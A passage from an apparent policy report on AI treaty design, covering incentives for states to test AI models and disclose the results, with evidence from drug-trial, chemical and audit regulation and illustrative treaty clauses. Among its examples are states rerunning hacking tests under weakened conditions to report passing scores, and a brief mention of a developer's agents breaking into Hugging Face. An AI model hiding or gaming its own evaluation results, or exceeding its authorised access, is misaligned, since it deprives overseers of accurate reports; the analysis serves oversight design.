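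Henry (2009) concludes in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* that when outsiders can't see how much research a biased party has done, that party has to do more of it and discloses everything it finds. The party is worse off, but society may benefit from the extra research, so a duty to disclose results can reduce welfare. Mandatory disclosure is more attractive in the cases Henry identifies where the party still withholds evidence.

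These findings weigh against combining visible testing with a concealment rule, not against registration itself. Under a missing-report rule, a state gains nothing by proving that it ran no test, because an untested model counts as a 1 anyway. Registration can then serve its purpose of revealing repeated runs and missing results.

Hidden testing also hurts states with little capacity to test. In a numerical example from DeMarzo and colleagues, the cost of testing an asset varies by owner, and about 47% of owners test. Before any tests, an asset is worth 50 on average. Owners who test receive an average price of about 57 before paying for the test. Those who don't test receive 44, because buyers can't tell who had a bad result and who couldn't afford to test. A missing-report rule is even harsher on states that can't test, so they need time and access to an outside tester.

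### Why testers choose easy tests

A state that does test may still choose a test that reveals little. DeMarzo and colleagues studied an asset owner who can choose among several tests, each of which may fail to produce a verifiable result. Buyers see which test he used only if he discloses a result. The owner ends up choosing the test that makes buyers value the asset least when he discloses nothing, a rule the researchers call the "minimum principle".

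The owner has reason to choose a test that makes silence look worse, even though he would like silence to look good, because buyers can't react to a change of test that they don't see. If he switches to a test whose failures are worse news, he can stay silent about those failures and buyers will still value silence at the old, higher level. He therefore keeps switching until no available test would make silence look worse.

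The five scores illustrate this for pass/fail tests. Suppose a test has an even chance of yielding no usable result, and a state discloses only a pass. The error in the last column is the average squared difference between the true score and the rival's estimate.

| Lowest passing score | Value of a pass | Value of silence | Error in the rival's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.67 | 1.83 |
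| 3 | 4 | 2.57 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2.63 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.56 |

A pass mark of 4 would inform the rival best, but the state prefers a pass mark of 3. If the rival expected the harder test, silence would be worth 2.63, and when the test gave a usable result, the state would average 3.38 with the harder test and 3.45 with the easier one. It would therefore switch to the easier test, even though the rival would know which test it passed.

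With a pass mark of 3, a model that scores exactly 3 will pass, and the rival will value it at 4. But 3 is closer to 2.57, the value the rival assigns to silence, than to 4, so the rival's estimate would be more accurate if the model failed. DeMarzo and colleagues show more generally that when owners choose their own pass/fail tests, the tests are too easy, and that a regulator can improve buyers' information by setting a minimum standard. If the cost of testing varies between owners, a slightly higher standard also reduces total spending on tests, because fewer owners test.

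An owner also gains nothing from finer detail among results he would disclose anyway. In the example, a report that distinguished a 3 from a 5 would raise the payoff from one and lower it from the other, leaving the average unchanged. Owners will therefore prefer simple tests if detail costs more or makes a test less reliable. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, where finer evidence always costs more, the sender never chooses a test with more than two possible findings, one good enough to certify and one it withholds, however small the extra cost.

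DeMarzo and colleagues find that owners choose easier tests if they are risk-averse, and harder ones if high values bring disproportionate rewards. Owners who privately expect a good result may also choose harder tests to set themselves apart. A state with a very safe model might do the same, but a treaty can't rely on such states because they are the least concerning.

Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, adds that a party can influence its reader by remaining selectively ignorant, even if it never hides what it learns. In the paper's model, a sender secretly investigates something that is either good or bad. If the sender can prove at least some good news, the reader ends up knowing exactly what the sender knows, but the sender has chosen what to find out. The reader does best when only conclusive good news is provable, because the sender then has a reason to learn the whole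 truth. AI safety tests can't meet this condition, because no set of tests can prove that an AI model is safe in every use. But the paper helps explain why vague reassurance should earn a state little credit.

A treaty should therefore specify the required tests and their pass marks. If it only required each state to report "a hacking test", a state could choose one just hard enough for a pass to look better than reporting nothing. The task-by-task scores in the template described earlier would expose some of these choices, but only if the test includes tasks hard enough to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

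### Whether states behave like sellers

The sellers in most of these models test only to impress buyers. A state also needs to know whether its own AI models are safe, since an accident could hurt its own people first. Suppose one AI model in five scores a 1, and releasing such a model untested would do 20 points of harm worldwide. If a tenth of that harm, or 2 points, falls on the state that built the model, a test that prevents the release saves the state 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, so the state will run the test if it costs less than 0.4, even under a concealment rule. The same test saves the world 4 points on average, so the state would still skip many tests that are worth running.

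Polinsky and Shavell show that if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless, customers no longer care about the risk and the firm gains nothing by hiding it. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, and the firm tests for its own reasons. If customers can also protect themselves by taking care, the firm wants to publish bad news, because their precautions reduce what it has to pay. A state that expected to suffer from its own runaway model might similarly warn its neighbours so that they could protect their networks, but states rarely pay for the harm they cause abroad.

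The model in Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2022) is closer to the position of such a state. A company and a regulator both want to withdraw an unsafe product, but the regulator demands more confidence in a product's safety before letting it stay in use. Further testing is free and may prove the product safe or unsafe. If it proves neither, both sides become somewhat more worried that the product is unsafe.

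Consider 100 models of which 80 are safe, and a treaty body that allows a model only if it has at least a 70% chance of being safe. Without further testing, all 100 stay in use. Suppose testing would prove 60 of them safe and 8 dangerous. Of the remaining 32, 20 are safe and 12 dangerous, so each has a 62.5% chance of being safe. If the body sees the test results, it will ban all 32.

If testing is open, a state that would accept a 40% chance of safety doesn't test. Testing would take 20 dangerous models out of use but also 20 safe ones, and by this state's standard, losing a safe model matters more than stopping a dangerous one. A more cautious state, with a standard of 60%, makes the opposite judgment and tests. If testing is hidden, both states test, withdraw the 8 models they know to be dangerous and say nothing about the rest. The body allows the remaining 92 because 80 of them are safe.

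| Arrangement | Dangerous models in use | Safe models withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Open testing, state accepts 40% | 20 | 0 |
| Open testing, state accepts 60% | 0 | 20 |
| Hidden testing, either state | 12 | 0 |
| Missing-report rule, either state | 0 | 20 |

Hidden testing thus works better than open testing when the state is much less cautious than the treaty body, and worse when they nearly agree, as Herresthal finds in general. The last row extends her model. If the body bans any model without a full report, the less cautious state has to test and report to keep any model in use, and it would rather keep the 60 proven models than none. The ban also withholds 20 safe models, which the body accepts because of its higher standard.

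Governments also have reasons to test that have nothing to do with safety. A military that wants to use a model for hacking has to know how well it hacks, so a concealment rule is unlikely to stop all testing of that ability. States would more likely run fewer of the tests the treaty lists and more of their own similar tests. The formal models reviewed here mostly treat testing as a choice between learning something and learning nothing, so they leave out this response. A missing-report rule can't prevent unlisted tests either, but it does require the listed ones.

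The predictions also depend on how rivals interpret silence. The concealment rule discourages testing because rivals accept that a silent state knows nothing, but a hostile government may not accept this. If it reads every silence as a 1, whatever the rule, a state that cares about that government's opinion will test whenever c is below 2, just as under a missing-report rule. If it reads silence as a 2, the state will test only when c is below 1. Suspicion could therefore preserve some of the testing that a concealment rule would otherwise discourage, though it would be unwise to design a treaty that relies on it.

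The same suspicion can make good results less valuable. Suppose a rival moves its estimate only halfway from 1 towards the score a state reports. Testing then raises the estimate from 1 to 2 on average, instead of to 3, and the state tests only if c is below 1. A rule that ties deployment to the result suffers less from this problem, because a state can get permission to deploy by satisfying the treaty body, even if its rivals remain unconvinced.

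## What happened when other testers had to disclose

In theory, a strictly enforced duty to disclose leads people to test less, but few researchers have measured whether it does. Most of the evidence concerns what people do with results they already have. It comes from laboratory games, drug trials, chemical safety reports and companies' audits of their own pollution.

### Silence in the laboratory

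The most relevant experiment closely resembles the earlier example of five equally likely scores. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal it to a second player, the receiver, or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

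Receivers knew that every sender had a number, so unraveling should have been complete. Instead, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when they saw nothing. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, so they stayed silent because they correctly expected to gain from it, not simply by mistake.

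If receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. Their numbers average 1.5, so the receivers' guess is one point too high on average.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A player who learns the true number after each round can work out which numbers senders usually withhold. A government would seldom get such feedback, because another state's hidden score might come out only after an accident, if at all.

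Excessive suspicion also goes uncorrected without feedback, and it is the more likely error between hostile governments. The governments that misread Iraq's missing records learned of their mistake only after the invasion.

In other experiments, a business competitor reads the disclosure. Ackert, Church and Sankar (1998), in *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition*, studied managers who could influence how much a rival firm produced by choosing what to tell it. The managers disclosed some of their information and withheld the rest. Firms also disclosed selectively in later experiments, where they sometimes had no information to disclose, and they still did so when the researchers changed how the firms competed and how similar their products were. Two rival states are more like these firms than like a seller and a customer, because the reader will use the information to compete.

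### Paying for information that a rival will see

In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders received their numbers for free. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure on Information Acquisition* (Miwa 2013), participants ran one of two competing firms and could pay to learn about demand in their industry. Whether to acquire information is the decision that matters most for testing. Those who paid made better production decisions, but mandatory disclosure made participants less willing to buy the information, since a rival could use it without paying.

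Miwa's experiment provides direct evidence that a duty to disclose can discourage people from finding things out. Firms in the experiment avoid paying for information because their competitors would share the benefit, whereas sellers in the models avoid testing because ignorance is safe.

Both reasons could apply to AI. A state might hesitate to develop an expensive test if it had to publish everything the test revealed about how models fail. A bare safety score is probably less useful to a rival than a demand forecast is to a competitor, so the effect may be weaker. Sending the details to inspectors in confidence would weaken it further.

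### The American law on clinical trials

Drug trials provide the longest record of mandatory disclosure of test results. In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of the dangers earlier. Dahm and colleagues describe how several scandals over selective reporting led to a duty to post trial results, imposed by the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007.

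The law applies to certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A sponsor has to register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The registration and results both go on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov.

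This is a concealment rule combined with registration. A company that runs no trial has nothing to post, but once it registers one, anyone can see if the deadline passes without results. The probability of detecting a missing result is therefore close to 1 if the company registered the trial and described its status honestly.

The law exempts most of the more than 500,000 studies that the website listed by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The exempt studies include phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people. The law also took effect slowly. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, reports that it came fully into force only for trials with results due after January 2018. This Oxford website tracks compliance because the FDA doesn't do so publicly.

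*FDAAA Has Helped With Trial Registration and Results Reporting, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2018) describes research by medical scholars at Yale and Harvard on 142 trials behind 37 psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. The scholars found that registration and reporting both improved after FDAAA became law. But medical journals had also begun to require registration in 2005, which may explain part of the change. The sample also includes only approved drugs, so we can learn little from it about failed drugs, whose results companies have the most reason to hide.

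The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the studies that were past their deadline and highly likely to be covered still had no results on the website. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have already submitted results that had not yet passed the website's quality checks.

*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research which found that some sponsors left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid posting results. They could do this because the deadline is counted from the trial's completion, which the sponsor reports. A state could delay an AI test report in the same way by calling a finished run unfinished. A treaty could prevent this by counting the deadline from the registered start date, which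 would be practical because most AI tests take days rather than years.

### Notices without fines

The FDA can punish a sponsor for a missing result, but only after several steps. It first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency may publish a notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that still hasn't complied 30 days after receiving the notice faces a fine of up to $10,000 a day, according to FDA slides. Dahm and colleagues cite several studies that describe even this maximum as too low.

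The FDA issued its first notice in April 2021, fourteen years after Congress passed the law. *Fourteen Years Later, FDA Flexes Its ClinicalTrials.gov Enforcement Authority* (Morgan Lewis, 2021) reports that the agency had sent more than 40 pre-notices by then. In July 2026, the FDA's ClinicalTrials.gov enforcement page listed eight notices and no fines. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026). That makes about ten notices in more than five years, while over 3,000 trials seemed to be missing results in a single month.

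In the slowest case on the FDA's list, a response letter came ten months after the notice. If the violation lasted that long, the fine could have reached about $2.7 million.

The few notices seem to have worked. UAEM, which campaigns for access to medicines, calls them "highly successful in yielding compliance", though it also criticises the FDA for never having fined anyone. The FDA lists a response letter for six of the eight notices. Sponsors may have complied because a notice is public, or because they believed a fine would come next. Those who received notices may also have been unusually easy to persuade, so notices might work less well on other sponsors.

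About 70% of covered trials have reported results even though the chance of a fine has been close to zero, so fear of fines can't explain much of the compliance. Some researchers depend on public grants, which the National Institutes of Health can withhold from those who don't report, and many sponsors presumably report because the law requires it. Governments might comply with a treaty for similar reasons, but the states most worth watching would be among those that didn't comply.

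Registration made missing results easy to detect, but many still went unreported. The earlier formula for the minimum fine assumes that punishment follows discovery, but the FDA can find a missing result by looking at a website and still rarely acts on it. An AI treaty with excellent registration could fail in the same way if each penalty required a separate decision by officials with other priorities.

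### Whether companies ran fewer trials

*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) examines whether disclosure also changed the trials themselves. It compares drug projects before and after the 2007 law, using differences in how much information was available beforehand. Companies suspended more ongoing projects after the law and started fewer new ones. An earlier draft, which covered industry trials begun between 2002 and 2012, estimated that the likelihood of suspension rose by 12.6%.

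The main explanation was that companies learned from each other's failures. A company developing a drug could now read the details of a competitor's failed trial for the same disease, and was more likely to stop its own project if it faced similar difficulties. The effect was stronger among companies short of money.

A study of a later rule, which extended disclosure to trials of unapproved products, suggests the opposite. It compares diseases for which companies had previously disclosed few results with diseases for which they had disclosed more. The rule should have affected the first group more, and new trials in that group rose by 11.9% relative to the second. The increase became significant a year after the change and remained when the researcher excluded COVID-19 trials.

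A third analysis suggests that companies became more cautious about trials they had already begun. In phase 2 cancer trials that had been running for two years, the average number of active sites fell from about eight to fewer than four after the policy changed. The researchers suggest that companies may have expanded their trials more slowly to avoid giving useful knowledge to competitors.

These results are hard to reconcile. After hearing of a failure, one company may abandon a project while another learns where to look instead, so the total number of trials could rise or fall. The studies also cover different rules and measure different things. Together they are good evidence that disclosure affects decisions about trials, but they don't establish that it reduces the number of trials.

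They are also an imperfect test of the theory that disclosure rules encourage ignorance. A company can't normally sell a new drug in the United States without trials, so if it stops testing, it gives up the drug. Fewer trials mean fewer drugs, and some of the abandoned ones would have failed anyway. Unless a treaty forbids it, an AI developer that stops testing could still release the same model, with less known about it.

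Regulators approve many drugs on condition that the company does further research, or with a promise that it will. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 summary of an article in JAMA Network Open, reports that companies completed this research for nearly nine in ten of these drugs, and that the vast majority of the results were published. This figure counts drugs rather than trials, so it isn't directly comparable with the FDA's 29.6%, but it suggests that companies usually do a specific test when a regulator asks for it.

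### Chemical companies and the duty to report risks

American chemical law comes closer to a pure concealment rule. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies that make, process or distribute chemicals to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The section doesn't require companies to look for such information. It also doesn't create a public register of studies in progress, so outsiders have no list that would show a study is missing.

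In 1991 the EPA offered companies a partial amnesty. If they searched their files and submitted studies they should have reported earlier, they would face fixed penalties capped at $1 million per company. They submitted more than 10,000 items, which showed how much they had left out. Some of these were probably precautionary, because companies had long disagreed with the agency about what counted as a substantial risk. Even so, companies disclosed far more under a predictable, limited penalty than they had under the threat of an unlimited one. A treaty could offer a similar period for correcting old reports, which Iraq never had on terms it trusted.

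Companies didn't disclose everything under the amnesty. DuPont had evidence in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. The EPA learned of this only two decades later, from a lawyer suing the company. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, a modest sum given the company's size and how long it had stayed silent.

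Meanwhile, many chemicals went untested. In 1998 the EPA reviewed about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found no publicly available results from basic toxicity tests for 43% of them, and a full set for only 7%. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of companies' notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. In 2016 Congress strengthened the EPA's powers to demand tests.

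These figures are consistent with the idea that a duty to report bad news discourages companies from looking for it, but they don't prove it. Companies might have tested just as little without section 8(e), because tests cost money and the law let them sell most chemicals untested. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 1997 that liability law also discouraged testing, since people harmed by an untested chemical struggle to prove what caused their illness. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the reporting duty from these other causes. European law instead made companies supply safety data before they could sell a chemical.

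### Audits that regulators promised not to use

Some American states tried to encourage self-testing by protecting the results instead of requiring companies to disclose them. An environmental audit is a company's own check on whether its plant complies with pollution law. Companies complained that an audit gave prosecutors a list of their violations. Oregon responded in 1993 with a law that kept audit reports out of court, a protection called audit privilege, and many other states followed. Some also granted immunity from certain penalties to companies that disclosed and corrected the violations they found.

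If fear of disclosure had been preventing audits, these laws should have led to more of them. A 1998 evaluation by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no measurable effect on how much companies audited. Surveys like this can miss small differences, and companies may not have trusted the protection because the federal EPA opposed audit privilege and could still bring its own cases. But the result is still evidence that fear of disclosure is not the main reason companies avoid looking for problems.

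A 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse suggests why. More than 90% of the responding companies that did audits said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them.

This seems to contradict the finding by Dahm and colleagues that better inspection can reduce testing, but the company they study can't improve its product after a bad result. A factory that finds a leak can repair it before the inspector arrives. AI developers can often retrain or restrict a model that fails, so the prospect of an independent retest may encourage them to test early. The effect would be weaker for flaws that nobody knows how to fix.

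In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied companies that used an EPA programme offering lower penalties to those that reported their own violations. They found that plants were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed. The study covers only reporting, so it can't show whether the plants had looked harder for violations.

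More audits don't necessarily make plants cleaner either. In 2011, Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford reported that auditing had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous-waste rules at factories in Michigan, a state with audit protections. Likewise, an AI safety test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result.

### How far the evidence applies to states

The table separates evidence about disclosing results from evidence about the decision to test.

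| Evidence | Decision it concerns | Finding | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues' experiment | Disclosure | People hide bad numbers, and many readers are too trusting | Strong, but stakes were low |
| US clinical-trial law | Disclosure | Reporting improved, but nearly 30% of covered studies lack results | Good on the gap, moderate on the law's effect |
| Chemical amnesty | Disclosure | Companies submitted over 10,000 items | Good evidence of earlier omissions |
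| Immunity for self-reported violations | Disclosure | Plants with immunity reported more | Moderate |
| Miwa's experiment | Whether to gather information | Mandatory disclosure reduced it | Controlled, but about market demand, not safety |
| Studies of drug projects | Whether to start or continue trials | Both decreases and increases | Careful comparisons that disagree |
| Gaps in chemical testing | Whether to test | Many chemicals had no basic tests | Weak on the cause |
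| Audit privilege | Whether to audit | No measurable effect | Weak to moderate |

The evidence that people withhold bad results is much stronger than the evidence that disclosure rules stop them from testing. Such rules could still greatly reduce testing under an AI treaty. None of these studies covered a fully enforced rule against concealment, where theory predicts testing would fall most. The FDA has barely enforced its rule, and the EPA often couldn't tell what companies knew.

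Firms facing a regulator also differ from states facing rivals. The FDA doesn't compete with drug companies, and it can enforce its rules in court. A state would be reporting to governments that might use a bad score against it, and no court could make it pay a fine. The experiments with competing firms include rivalry, but not the same stakes. Only a few states have leading AI developers, so one government's decision could matter more than any average across thousands of companies.

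The comparison is closer within each country, where private companies run many of the tests and a government would have to pass its own laws to obtain the results. Those companies could delay reports, leave runs marked as unfinished or avoid tests that might embarrass them, much as drug and chemical companies have done. The evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to how developers would treat their own government, but a poor guide to whether that government would pass on what it learned.

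## Requiring the test as well as the report

American law let companies sell many chemicals untested. Since 2007 the European Union has tried to prevent such sales with REACH, a regulation built on the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year has to file safety data on it before selling it. An AI treaty could similarly require a fixed set of tests for every model above some threshold. A state that did not run the tests would be in breach, whether or not it had anything to hide.

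### What Europe got from "no data, no market"

Under REACH, a company that sells more of a chemical must provide more data. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from the British regulator that runs a national version of the system, describes the requirements as cumulative, so each higher tonnage band adds to the requirements of the lower ones. For AI models, training compute could replace tonnage. A mid-sized model might require two tests and a very large one ten.

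The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first checks that a file is complete, meaning that every required field contains data or a justification for omitting them. It rejects files that stay incomplete, but it doesn't judge the quality of the data at this stage. Officials examine only some files in depth, usually after the chemical is on sale.

The rule did get companies to file registrations. JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* reports that ECHA had examined 15,500 registrations by the end of 2024, or 23% of the total, which implies that companies had submitted about 67,000.

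Their quality was much worse. *REACH Compliance*, a German government study, screened more than 1,800 files on high-volume chemicals and found only one that met the requirements on every point it examined. For 42% of the files, the researchers couldn't reach a firm conclusion, often because the company had used data on a similar chemical or had argued that it didn't need to run the test. In the files that clearly failed, companies had often tested a different material from the one they registered or hadn't followed the proper test guidelines. An AI developer could likewise test a different version of a model or use an altered version of a test, which is why the reporting template includes fingerprints of both.

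ECHA's own checks also found many gaps. In 2016, 183 checks led to 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2024 the agency made 313 checks and sent 208 decisions demanding more data. The average file is better than these figures suggest, because ECHA mostly checks files it already suspects. But CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, which summarises the agency's June 2026 review, still describes substantial non-compliance in many files and a backlog in following it up.

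Weak enforcement probably explains part of this. ECHA can demand data, but it has no legal power to take a chemical off the market after a failed check, as CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers* points out. That is up to national authorities, and some of them do very little. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) reports that a third of member states do no checks to enforce the restrictions on PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals. In practice, the principle has mostly required companies to submit a file, even if the data in it are inadequate.

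Checks made before sale have been more effective. EU Transition Pathways, a European Commission website, reports that inspectors carried out 2,603 targeted checks on imports, and that almost every non-compliant product they caught at the border was either refused entry or let in only after the importer had corrected the problem. An AI treaty should therefore keep a model out of use until someone has judged the quality of its test reports, or at least give the body that judges them the power to suspend the model.

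Two smaller faults in the chemicals system would matter more for AI. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes that companies are slow to update their registrations. An AI model, unlike a chemical, may change after it is registered. Exemptions for existing products can also last a long time. HSE found that most of the files it had received by the end of 2025 contained little data, because companies with older registrations still had extra time to supply it. A five-year exemption for existing AI models could leave them untested for as long as they are in use.

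### Putting the test in other hands

Even when a test is required, a state can easily run it badly, so a treaty could have its own agency run the test instead. *Article XIII* of the draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book would let the treaty's agency demand tests of any model that a member has declared. The agency's officials would run the tests at its premises or in a monitored data centre, using methods that the agency chooses and may change. A state could then not avoid a test that the agency demands, pick an easy version of it, or hide the result.

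However, the article would apply in a world with much tighter limits on training than today's. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Members would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before starting them, and the agency could refuse permission if its staff didn't get enough access to the data. The tests in Article XIII serve mainly to show whether limits like these need to change. A treaty that allowed larger models could use the same method, but it would need to make the tests compulsory, because under Article XIII the agency "may require" them but doesn't have to.

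Article XIII also shifts the problem of nondisclosure from the state to the agency. Other members may learn which tests took place and may receive a summary of the results, but they aren't entitled to either. The agency may release details if its Director-General thinks this could be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A government that hears nothing about a rival's model therefore can't tell whether the model passed, failed or is still waiting for a test. The agency should at least have to publish which required tests each model has completed and whether the model may be used.

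Under the draft treaty, a state may also go ahead with a proposed training run if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the period by giving notice. This protects states from delays, but it would be the wrong default for a safety test, because an understaffed agency would end up approving models that nobody had examined. Allowing states to appeal against excessive delay, as the draft also does, would be a safer way to protect them.

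Governments have begun to ask for outside testing in much more general terms. In September, leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They also urged UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 21 countries among the signatories, along with the European Commission.

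The leaders didn't say which tests they meant, what would count as failing or what would happen to a model that nobody had tested. They did ask for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, which would help states that can't run the tests themselves.

In November, nine governments and nine companies went a little further on reporting. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. Each signatory can presumably still decide which findings are too sensitive to publish. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth.

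### Making bad news safe to report

A state required to run a test may still fear the result. The treaty can make testing more attractive by promising not to punish a bad score reported on time, keeping the score confidential, and giving the developer time to fix the model.

The earlier deployment example shows how much this could matter. The state has a 60% chance of passing, approval is worth 10 points and an untested model stays out of use. If reporting a failure brings a sanction of 5 points, such as a fine or public censure, testing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points on average, before its cost. Without the sanction, it is worth 6. Now suppose there is no sanction and the developer gets time to repair a failed model. Repairs succeed half the time and lead to a late approval worth 8 points after the cost of repairs. Testing is then worth 6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 8 = 7.6 points.

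Protection also affects the temptation to hide a failure. Suppose the state could rerun the test until it got a lucky pass and file only that run. If ρ is the detection probability and R is what the state would get by reporting the failure honestly, the smallest penalty that deters this is:

F = ((1 − ρ) × 10 − R) / ρ

The table uses a detection probability of 0.25. The third column is for a state that already expects its model to fail.

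| Treatment of a failure reported on time | Highest testing cost the state will accept | The same, if it expects to fail | Smallest penalty that deters hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction worth 5 points | 4 | Never tests | 50 |
| No sanction | 6 | Never tests | 30 |
| No sanction, and time to repair | 7.6 | 4 | 14 |

Allowing time to repair a model that fails the test has the largest effect on the states that matter most, those that expect to fail. A penalty for not testing would also persuade some of them to test, but a government will more readily accept the prospect of an approved model than another punishment.

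The draft treaty contains part of this idea. A state that discovers an above-limit training run on its territory must report it and stop it, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval. The article offers no leniency in return, so a government that finds such a run might prefer to end it without reporting it. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration waives the penalty for pilots who break a rule unintentionally if they report it to NASA within ten days, unless the incident was a crime or an accident.

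An AI treaty would need similar limits, because a promise of protection is easy to abuse. A state could report a developer's reckless test and claim immunity for the damage, so the promise should cover only the score. If this promise had existed in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could have safely reported its agents' hacking scores but would still have had to answer for the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer could also "repair" a model by training it on the tasks it had failed, so the retest has to use new ones. And a state could keep asking for extensions. That does little harm while the model is out of use, but the treaty has to ensure that the developer isn't using it internally.

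Confidential filing is the hardest part to defend. It protects a state from embarrassment and from rivals who might exploit a weakness, but those rivals also share the risk if the model escapes. The agency would need the right to warn them in an emergency. If it used that right often, states would stop trusting its promise of confidentiality.

### An illustrative sequence of clauses

The clauses below are the author's own illustration and don't come from any treaty or draft. The numbers are guesses meant to make the sequence concrete.

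1. **Duty to test.** A member state declares every model above the training threshold on the day its training ends. Nobody may use the model, inside or outside the developer's company, until it has passed the tests listed in an annex. Models already in use have 12 months to comply.
2. **Filing deadline.** Within 30 days of the declaration, the state files a report on each required test, including all earlier runs.
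3. **Reason codes.** Each field contains a value or a reason code. If a form is missing, the agency reads every field in it as "not tested".
4. **Notice.** Within seven days of a missed deadline, the agency tells the state which results are missing and what would satisfy it.
5. **Rebuttal.** The state then has 30 days to supply the result, ask the agency to run the test, or show that the test doesn't apply.
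6. **Inspection.** If the gap remains, or if there is credible evidence of a hidden run, agency officials test the model and examine the logs. They also retest a quarter of all models with complete reports, chosen at random.
7. **Graded consequence.** A failure reported on time brings no sanction, and the developer has 90 days to repair the model for a retest. A result still missing after clause 5 costs the state three months of treaty privileges. Hiding a result or refusing an inspection costs it 12 months and brings extra inspections. A sanction takes effect unless a majority of members votes to stop it.

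### A state that didn't test and a state that hid a result

State A declares a new model, suspects that it would do alarmingly well on the hacking test, and does not run the test. The deadline passes on day 30, and the agency has sent a notice by day 37. The model is already out of use. If A says it has no qualified testers, the agency runs the test and the matter ends there, whatever the score. If A does nothing, inspectors arrive after day 67 to run the test, and A loses its privileges for three months, or for 12 if it turns the inspectors away.

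A would have the best chance of avoiding the test if it never declared the model, but then it would have to hide the training run, which is harder than hiding a test.

State B does run the test, and its model solves 24 of the 60 hacking tasks, over the limit of 15. B withholds this result, tests the model again with poorer tools and less time, and reports a run in which it solved 14. Every field has an entry, so the agency sends no notice, and the first five clauses don't stop B.

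B's main risk is the random retest. Suppose the agency retests this model and finds that it solves 23 tasks, which is over the limit. The agency can take the model out of use immediately. But the difference between 14 and 23 doesn't prove that B hid anything, since the agency's testers may have tried harder, so the agency asks for the logs. If an entry is missing and the fingerprints deposited with the agency show that it once existed, B has to explain the gap or face the 12-month suspension. If the logs look intact and no employee talks, B loses only the use of the model.

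B would have done better to report the first run, because it would then have had 90 days to repair the model without sanction. Whether a government would see it that way depends on how likely it thinks a retest is. *Mind the Gap*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), describes the same reasoning. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) picks most files for in-depth checks because of specific concerns, but it also picks some at random so that no company can be certain of avoiding a check.

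### Old tests, evasive models and minimum effort

A list of required tests would go out of date much faster for AI than for chemicals. A standard toxicity test can stay useful for decades, but an AI test may lose its value in months because developers train on leaked tasks or because nearly every model solves every task. The list would also lack tests for dangers that nobody foresaw.

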